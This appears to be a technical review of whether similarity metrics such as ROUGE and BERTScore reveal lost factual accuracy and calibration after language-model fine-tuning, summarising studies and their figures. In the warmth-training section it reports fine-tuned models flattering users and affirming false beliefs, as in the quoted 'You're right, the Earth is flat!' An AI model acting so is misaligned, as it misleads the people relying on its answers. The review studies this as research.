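All of these accuracies measure agreement with human judgments, so what they show depends on what the humans were judging. In the Microsoft data, raters gave each translation one overall score and could mark a critical error only by lowering that score. Suppose fine-tuning makes a pharmacy assistant's answers read better but adds a wrong dosage to one in a hundred. Its average overall rating could well rise, and a metric that preferred the new model would then count as correct, even though the pharmacy would have good reason to reject that model.

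*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024), a review of recent test collections, describes a further problem with summarization metrics. Most of the widely used collections contain news articles, and a metric that works on news may fail elsewhere. In one experiment cited in the review, metrics based on question answering and entailment had correlations with human judgments of 0.45 to 0.59 on news and −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts.

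A metric's reliability depends as much on the systems being compared as on the texts. Dai and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which GPT-3's summaries scored much lower on automatic metrics than those of the best fine-tuned models, although people preferred GPT-3's. The metrics had seemed acceptable while every system had learned to write like the references, but they failed on a system that wrote differently.

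Dai and colleagues also found that researchers define the same quality differently. SummEval defines a consistent summary as one whose facts agree with the article and which reproduces all of the facts. Another project counts only agreement with the source and excludes personal and social statements. A summary containing only one correct fact would do well under the second definition but badly under the first. A developer who reads that a metric "correlates with consistency" has to find out which definition the raters used.

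In their position paper, Dai and colleagues propose more varied test collections rather than better metrics. WMT25 has since done some of this for translation, using harder texts, more languages and newer systems. The ranking of the metrics changed, which supports Dai and colleagues' point that a metric's accuracy on one collection may not hold on another.

### When ROUGE decides which answers are wrong

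Researchers also use similarity metrics to test other measuring tools, and errors in the metric then carry over into those tests. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines hallucination detectors, which are meant to flag false answers without access to the correct one. Many rely on signs of uncertainty, such as the low probability the model assigned to its own words. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and they have often used ROUGE to decide. An answer counts as false if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is below 0.3.

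That rule can fail correct answers written as full sentences. If the reference is "1967", the five-word answer "The pool closed in 1967" scores 0.33 and passes, but "The pool closed in 1967, a year after its owner died" scores 0.17 and counts as false. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six words or more fails.

Janiak and colleagues had two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three datasets. They labeled each answer separately with ROUGE and with GPT-4o-mini as judge, then tested the detectors against both sets of labels. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

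| Detector, model and dataset | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity, Llama, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 |

The abstract reports a drop of up to 45.9%. This figure comes from the top row and is the loss divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score of 0.852, the loss is 31%. Not every detector got worse, since with Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's.

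Much of the inflation seems to come from length. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's internal representations vary across several answers to the same question, had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length for Mistral. A detector that mainly responds to length will look accurate if long answers also tend to be labeled false. With the same labeling, a model fine-tuned to answer in three words would seem to hallucinate less, even if it had gained no knowledge.

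Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers to find out whether ROUGE or the judge had labelled them better. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE had marked as false were false, compared with 74% for the judge. Each caught 96% of the false answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. The judge's errors could also account for some of the fall in the detectors' scores.

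BERTScore would not have been a better source of labels than ROUGE. Its average AUROC for separating correct from false answers, as determined by the judge, was 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE.

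## Would a similarity score reveal lost factual accuracy after narrow fine-tuning?

When Janiak and colleagues used ROUGE to label answers, it marked many correct ones as false. But a developer who has just fine-tuned a model wants to know whether the score will fall if the model starts getting facts wrong. A direct test would measure both accuracy and similarity before and after fine-tuning. The best studies of lost accuracy did not compute similarity scores, and studies that did compute them mostly tested accuracy on small samples. Part of the answer therefore has to be inferred.

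### Warmer answers, more errors

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning or factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals, then fine-tuned five models on the warm answers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. Restack's training data was made in much the same way, but with Gemini doing the rewriting.

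Each model answered questions from four collections in its own words before and after the training. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grading against human annotations for 235 answers.

| Questions | What they test | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
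| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so errors became about 60% more common.

The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. It widened to almost 12 points when the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and adds "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

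Two standard tests showed almost none of this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Most of the models had therefore probably kept their knowledge but become less willing to contradict people. A developer who replaced the similarity check with MMLU would have measured accuracy but still missed the problem.

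Ibrahim and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would reduce accuracy, they trained three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates then ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. The paper acknowledges that the cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth, but this control shows that a new tone doesn't always reduce accuracy. Developers therefore can't tell from a change in style whether the error rate also changed.

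### Scientific training and missing citations

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, studied models that other teams had trained further on scientific text. Their benchmark, SciFactCheck, consists of 2,500 scientific concepts from five fields. Each of 18 models wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on every concept, then listed supporting references. Fourteen of the relevant comparisons come from seven pairs, each consisting of a scientific model and the general model it was built from.

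One program split the paragraphs into claims and checked them against a survey article on the concept. Another looked up the references in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications. If a model lists n references and v of them exist, then

precision P = v / n

recall R = v / 5, up to a maximum of 1

The citation score is the F1 of the two, and the models gave a median of 5 references. Each table cell shows the general model's score and then the scientific model's.

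| General model → scientific model | Supported claims | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
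| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |

Citation scores fell in every pair. Supported claims fell in five pairs and hardly changed in the two Tulu pairs. The Tulu pairs are the closest parallel to a developer's narrow fine-tuning, because SciTulu was trained only on example tasks and their answers. SciLitLLM and S1-Base were first trained on large collections of papers, which is a much bigger intervention.

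The size of that second change is hard to interpret. SciTulu 7B and its base model often repeated the two sample references in the prompt, which the scoring program ignored, so their scores partly reflect a failure to follow the instruction. The 70B pair is less affected by this problem, but SciTulu 70B listed only 2.1 references on average, compared with 5.1 for Tulu 2 70B. A model that lists only two references, both genuine, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, for a score of 0.57. Some of the drop may therefore come from listing fewer references instead of inventing more.

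The claim scores are even less reliable. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues had people judge 958 claims, the verdicts of the program that produced the middle column matched theirs 61% of the time, barely more than chance. Even the annotators agreed with one another on only 72% of claims. A second claim checker, which searches the web and matched people's judgments 69% of the time, scored OpenScholar above its base model, reversing the result in the table. The citation program correctly judged 90% of the 115 references that a person checked.

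The paper also reports that scientific models sounded more certain while being less certain internally. The researchers measured how certain the text sounded with a program that rates sentences from 1 to 6, and internal certainty by the average log-probability a model assigned to its own words. Over all models, the scientific group had a slightly higher median certainty rating (4.87 against 4.84) and a lower median log-probability (−0.154 against −0.125, or roughly 86% per word against 88%). But only two of the seven pairs, Qwen3 8B and Tulu 2 7B, showed this combination. In the Qwen2.5 14B pair, both measures moved the other way. Neither measure compares confidence with correctness, so this isn't a test of calibration.

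SciFactCheck has no reference paragraphs, so it has no similarity scores. A similarity metric would probably rate some invented citations as close to genuine ones, because an invented article can have a plausible title, a real journal and perfect formatting.

### How new facts damage old ones

The warm models seem to have kept most of what they knew. But fine-tuning can also damage the knowledge itself, and researchers understand fairly well how that happens.

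In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment on PaLM 2, a Google model that has since been retired. To find out which facts the model could already recall, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, sampling many answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its most likely answer was right with all ten sets. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

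The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had done no harm. After 50 passes it had memorized all of them, and it did worse on questions outside the training set. The effect was largest for a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on other, highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. For a model trained only on highly known facts, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 98.4%.

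A simple equation fitted the accuracy on new questions quite well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves about 36.4%. The second model reproduces every training answer perfectly, so a developer who trained until the answers matched their references would have trained past the best version.

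Later work may help explain why a new fact about one place might disturb an old fact about another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites one team's finding that once a model had learned a new fact, it became more likely to produce the words of that answer in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea with invented places. Some had names that sounded like real cities, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned a real country for each invented place, and the researchers then tested it on real places it already knew before the training. With a million invented facts, accuracy on the real places fell by 39 points when the names were city-like and by at most 4 points when they were codes. The model learned both kinds completely, so a lack of capacity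 can't explain the loss.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the city-like names with bits of code, and taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind. "Similarity" in the table is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
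|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain this pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as a single grid of numbers. Each fact links a key k, which represents the subject, to a direction u, which represents the answer. When the model takes a training step on a new subject j with the answer a, its score for any answer y to a question about an old subject h changes by

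η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h)

where η is the size of the training step and ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random code pushes just as hard, but its overlap with Milan is small. The account is deliberately simplified and predicts which facts suffer most, not by how much.

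If it is right, similarity metrics may have trouble detecting the resulting errors. A model that says Milan is in Greece has replaced one country name with another, and country names tend to have similar embeddings. The answer is still grammatical and on topic, and it differs from the reference by one word. This is an inference, since Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct.

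They also found a remedy, called self-distillation. The model first trains for one pass on facts it already knows, to learn the format of the task, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of it at that point. Training then continues on all the facts with an added penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy's predictions

The penalty discourages the model from changing its word probabilities more than the new facts require. It reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned the new facts almost as well. LoRA and several other methods that restrict changes to the weights helped much less. They left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation, so using LoRA does not ensure that a model stays accurate on old facts.

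A test on ordinary training data gave a milder version of the same result. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. An LLM judge preferred the model's answers to a standard set of rival answers 38.8% of the time before training and 50.5% of the time after it. Accuracy on previously learned facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The two "after" figures come from different points in training, but a developer who looked only at the preference score would have seen a clear improvement. With self-distillation, the preference score rose to 52.3% and accuracy rose to 85.2%.

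### Similarity scores and other judgments of the same models

Developers still treat rising similarity scores as proof that fine-tuning worked. *MeddeX* (2026) describes a system that analyses medical reports using a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. Fine-tuning raised its BLEU score by 71%, its ROUGE scores by 9% to 12% and its BERTScore by 0.8%, and the paper concludes that "the relative improvements are what validate the fine-tuning approach". The BERTScore before fine-tuning was 0.8765. If that is a raw score, it is not far above the baseline for unrelated sentences, which Zhang and colleagues' figures imply is about 0.83.

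In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a similar claim with a second measure. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a much older model, on patient-doctor conversations written by ChatGPT. On 84 test conversations, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.18 to 0.22 and BLEU from 0.003 to 0.022, and every metric they tried showed a statistically significant gain. They had removed truncated answers beforehand, one kind of failure that similarity scores can detect.

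They then had GPT-4 rate 20 answers from each model from 1 to 5. The average accuracy rating fell from 2.80 to 2.65, and the other three ratings also dipped slightly. None of the drops is close to statistically significant, though the paper calls the result a "profound disagreement". If the reported p-value of 0.69 comes from an ordinary t-test, the true change in accuracy could be anything from a loss of about 0.9 to a gain of about 0.6. The study shows that every similarity score rose clearly without any visible rise in accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy itself fell.

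In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models to answer questions about French plant descriptions, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of the answers. The correlation with the expert's accuracy ratings was 0.32 for BERTScore, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.22 for BLEU. BERTScore therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

The answers averaged 4.74 out of 5 for accuracy, which leaves little variation for any metric to track and probably lowers the correlations. In one printed example, the model was asked the colour of the hairs under a leaf and correctly described them as white, dense and semi-erect. It got a ROUGE-L of 22 out of 100 because the reference said only that they were white. Nainia and colleagues warn that wrong answers can also get high scores, which is plausible, but none of their printed examples shows this. They also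 didn't test the base models, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning did damage.

In the most informative of these studies, *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) compared seven systems. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 on question-answer pairs from the literature on electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They tested these models against the untuned versions, versions that looked up relevant passages before answering (retrieval), and Claude Sonnet 3.7. A cardiologist graded each system's answers to 50 questions. The last column gives each system's median rank, where 1 is best.

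| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Multiple choice | Cardiologist's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.427 | 0.390 | 88.2% | 3 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.406 | 0.370 | 84.3% | 5.5 |
| Llama 70B | 0.385 | 0.348 | 81.5% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.366 | 0.340 | 81.7% | 1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.354 | 0.294 | 73.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B with retrieval | 0.348 | 0.286 | 85.0% | 1 |
| Llama 70B with retrieval | 0.256 | 0.018 | 86.5% | 1 |

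The two retrieval systems had the lowest ROUGE-1 and BERTScores, yet the cardiologist graded them joint first with Claude. Choosing a system by similarity would have meant rejecting two of the three best. The fine-tuned models had the highest similarity scores, but the cardiologist ranked each one equal to its untuned version.

However, the higher similarity scores did reflect real learning on questions like those in the training data. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 7 points for the larger model and 11 for the smaller. An LLM judge also marked about 50 more of the smaller model's 417 answers as correct after fine-tuning.

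Ten of the cardiologist's 50 questions asked for single facts, and on those the fine-tuned models did as well as their base models or better. The other 40 asked for lists or for relationships between several characteristics, and on these both fine-tuned models gave more answers that were completely wrong than their base models did. The untuned 70B model had been in the top group on these 40 questions, but fine-tuning lowered its performance to about the level of the untuned 8B model. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to showing a regression that a similarity score missed, though it depends on one cardiologist and 40 questions.

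Ahrens and colleagues suggest that the training questions were too simple and too uniform. If so, a better metric on the same held-out questions would not have helped, because the developer also needs to test the model on kinds of questions that the training didn't cover.

### How many errors would lower the score?

A gain in similarity from style can outweigh the loss from new errors, as with the pool sentence and the Restack scores, and the warmth experiment gives a realistic rate of new errors for comparing the two. If fine-tuning raises the average similarity by g through style and the share of wrong answers by e, the average score falls only if each new wrong answer lowers its own score by more than g/e. In the warmth experiment e averaged 0.074, and OpenAI's models gained 0.02 in the Restack check, so each new wrong answer would have to lower its own score by more than 0.27. Negating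 the sentence about the grants programme lowered its cosine similarity by 0.02. For ROUGE-1, the clinical dialogue study suggests a g of about 0.04, so each error would have to lower the answer's score by more than 0.5. The wrong year in the pool sentence lowered its score by 0.09.

A mixed set of test questions would make the loss even harder to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth on 1,500 held-out prompts divided equally among six types, including factual questions. If a developer used such a set and the extra errors occurred only in the factual questions, the overall share of wrong answers would rise by 1.2 percentage points. Each error would then need to lower its answer's score by 1.6, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

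Even with no gain from style, 7.4 extra errors per hundred answers, each lowering an answer's score by 0.02, would reduce the average by only 0.0015. In a test of 1,000 answers, chance differences in wording could easily hide a drop that small.

These figures combine results from different models and metrics, so they show only the likely scale of the problem. The warmth experiment didn't include similarity scores. Goyal and colleagues measured both ROUGE and factual errors while fine-tuning BART, an older model, and both rose.

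The score also depends on the choice of references. If the references are warm, the warm model scores higher for matching their style. If they are the original, neutral answers, its new tone will probably lower the score, which a developer might take as a warning. But a lower score would not reliably indicate lost accuracy, because the cold models' change in tone could lower their scores too, and they lost little or no accuracy. A developer could check whether both scores fall by fine-tuning a warm and a cold version of the same model and scoring them against the same neutral references.

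Word matching can measure accuracy when the reference contains only the fact. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and found that this measure agreed closely with a score based on shared words. Their references were single names, such as "Punta Gorda" for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, and the model had learned to answer in the same form, so a wrong name had no correct words around it to raise its score.

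## Can a similarity score show whether a model's confidence is still calibrated?

Even an exact-match metric, which can confirm that "Punta Gorda" is the right answer, doesn't show whether the model was confident or guessing. Developers often need to know this. For example, a pharmacy might let a model answer questions when it is at least 90% confident and send the rest to a pharmacist. If fine-tuning makes the model overconfident, it will answer questions that should have gone to the pharmacist, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

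### Where to find a model's confidence

Developers can read confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens. On a multiple-choice question, they look at the probability of the chosen letter. For a longer answer of n tokens, a common measure is the average:

confidence = (1/n) Σₜ p(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and measure how often its answers agree. If nine out of ten answers give 1967 as the year the pool closed, the confidence in that year is 90%. Semantic entropy, a more refined version, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

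Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. The answer, which may be a statement such as "I am 90% sure" or a word from a scale, is called stated or verbalized confidence.

Measures of a model's confidence can disagree. For instance, the scientific models tested on SciFactCheck sounded slightly more certain than the general ones but assigned lower probabilities to their own words.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

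Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that each cover 10 percentage points. It compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score uses no bins. It takes the confidence f in each answer and the outcome o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared difference:

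Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose two models give the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right. Model A assigns every answer 70% confidence, and model B assigns every answer 95%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the references | the same | the same |
| ECE | \|0.70 − 0.70\| = 0 | \|0.70 − 0.95\| = 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27 |

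Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. A model that assigned 100% to the right answers and 0% to the wrong ones would also have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0 instead of 0.21. The Brier score therefore measures both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is worth reporting alongside ECE. ECE is also noisy in small tests. With 100 new questions, model A's ECE would average nearly 0.04 by chance alone.

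The result also depends on where the confidence comes from. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of each kind of confidence for three instruction-following models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Model | Token probabilities | Agreement (semantic entropy) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
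| Olmo2 7B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

No measure was best for all three models, so a developer should test the one that the product will actually use.

### Identical answers with different confidence

A similarity metric compares texts, but calibration is how a model's confidence relates to its correctness, and here the confidence isn't in the text. Models A and B produce the same texts, so ROUGE, BERTScore and cosine similarity give them the same scores. Adding questions or improving the references won't change that. Any other measure that uses only the answers, including exact match and an LLM judge's rating of their quality, has the same limitation.

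Two such models are easy to make. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each candidate token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how these scores turn into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal but never changes their order. On a question with two options, raising the temperature from 1 to about 3.5 lowers the likelier option's probability from 95% to 70%. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports that raising the temperature on yes-or-no questions lowered Gemma-31B's ECE and Brier score without changing any of its answers.

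Confidence can change even if neither the model nor the temperature does. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct, presenting the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The average increase was 16 percentage points when they measured confidence by the probability of "true", and 27 points when the model chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

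### Hedging words

Stated confidence and hedges like "probably" and "may" appear in the text, so a similarity metric can in principle register them, but the effect is small and the score can rise when calibration gets worse. If the reference is the sentence about the pool that closed in 1967, an otherwise identical answer with "probably" before "closed" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.96, the same as with "never" in that place. Without "probably", the answer scores 1.00. Fine-tuning that teaches the model to drop the hedge therefore raises the score, even if the model is only guessing at the year. If the reference did contain "probably", dropping it would lower the score by the same 0.04.

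Embedding similarity is not much more sensitive to changes in expressed certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two language models edit 400 sentences from scientific papers to sound more or less certain, changing as little else as possible. The edits typically affected two to four words, for example by replacing "is" with "may be". The median cosine similarity between the original and edited sentences was close to 1, which the researchers took as evidence that the edits had preserved the meaning. Yet when three of the researchers compared a sample of the pairs, they mostly agreed on which sentences had become more or less certain.

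Such small edits can matter a great deal to whoever acts on the text. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested AI agents that had to approve or deny access requests. When their notes contained the false statement "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When the notes described her as "probably" an admin, two models wrongly granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

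Rewriting may also remove hedges from the reference answers before training starts. Restack and the warmth researchers both had a language model rewrite the answers they trained on. Belem and colleagues had five models do similar rewriting and used another model to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of paraphrased scientific findings, and in 13% to 27% of radiology sentences simplified for patients. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the medical texts. People disagree a good deal about how certain a sentence sounds, so the exact rates are uncertain.

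Carefully hedged references wouldn't solve the problem either, because the right amount of hedging depends on the model. If one model is right about drug interactions 60% of the time and another 95% of the time, the first should hedge much more, so no single reference can express the right confidence for both.

Even a perfect count of hedges would be a poor test of calibration. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5.

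### What fine-tuning does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became much less so after further training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six newer open-weight models. They compared each pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU, using the same prompt for both and reading confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer options.

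| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 0.04 → 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.06 → 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 0.10 → 0.22 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated, so a developer who tested accuracy instead of similarity would have seen only the improvement. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE by almost another 0.03 on average.

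Instruction tuning is much broader than the fine-tuning most developers do, but small, narrow datasets can also leave a model badly overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on 580 examples from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The model then answered 78% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.205. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that the older Llama-2-7B reached 68% accuracy on a similar small WinoGrande set with an ECE of 0.308, which suggests that it was nearly 99% confident on average. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports lower ECEs after ordinary LoRA training, with 0.103 on the smallest WinoGrande set and 0.023 to 0.068 on five other datasets. These comparisons start from the fine-tuned model, so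 they don't show how much of the calibration error existed before fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also tested a likely cause, the model's familiarity with the training data, by training copies of it on equally large datasets with different proportions of facts it already knew. Calibration was worse when more of the data was familiar. On familiar data, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept going up. This happens because the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer, so raising p lowers the loss even when the model is already right. Going from 90% to 99% confidence in a correct answer cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 but doesn't improve accuracy. On unfamiliar data, accuracy and confidence rose together.

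Developers face a tradeoff in choosing fine-tuning data. Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. found that learning unfamiliar facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, while Wang et al. found that familiar facts make it overconfident. Removing familiar data doesn't reliably fix the overconfidence. When Wang et al. deleted a quarter of it, calibration improved on one science dataset and got worse on another.

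For longer outputs, nobody can yet predict whether fine-tuning will improve or worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering and mathematics, with twelve measures of confidence. The study tested how well each measure ranked good outputs above bad ones, which is related to calibration but not the same as ECE. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. Token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while agreement among samples tended to become underconfident. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70.

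Some of these changes may reflect the starting point, since several models had not learned the task before fine-tuning. When the study compared the first round of training with the last, confidence got worse in about as many cases (110), but only two of those changes were statistically significant. The study also scored translations and answers by their overlap with references, a problem that Janiak and colleagues found in tests of hallucination detectors.

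*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes other tests of confidence that rely on BERTScore or sentence embeddings in the same way. Suppose model A is perfectly calibrated and answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If a metric wrongly rejects 20 of those correct answers, the model's measured accuracy falls to 50%, and it appears to have an ECE of 0.20.

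### Preference training and repair

Many models go through preference training, in which they learn to favor the responses that people liked better. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 to 0.20 on multiple-choice questions for four models trained this way. Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one response, and that this habit carries over to questions with right and wrong answers. They deliberately chose badly calibrated models and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent, so their figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

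The simplest repair is temperature scaling. The developer collects questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the best calibration on them, and uses it from then on. Calibration-aware training changes the fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for high confidence, but only on examples the model already knows. Lin and colleagues treat the LoRA matrices as uncertain and average the predictions from several versions of them, which lowers confidence when the versions disagree. The table shows ECE before and after each repair.

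| Study and model | Unrepaired | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.049 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.070–0.094 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Olmo2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
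| Xiao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

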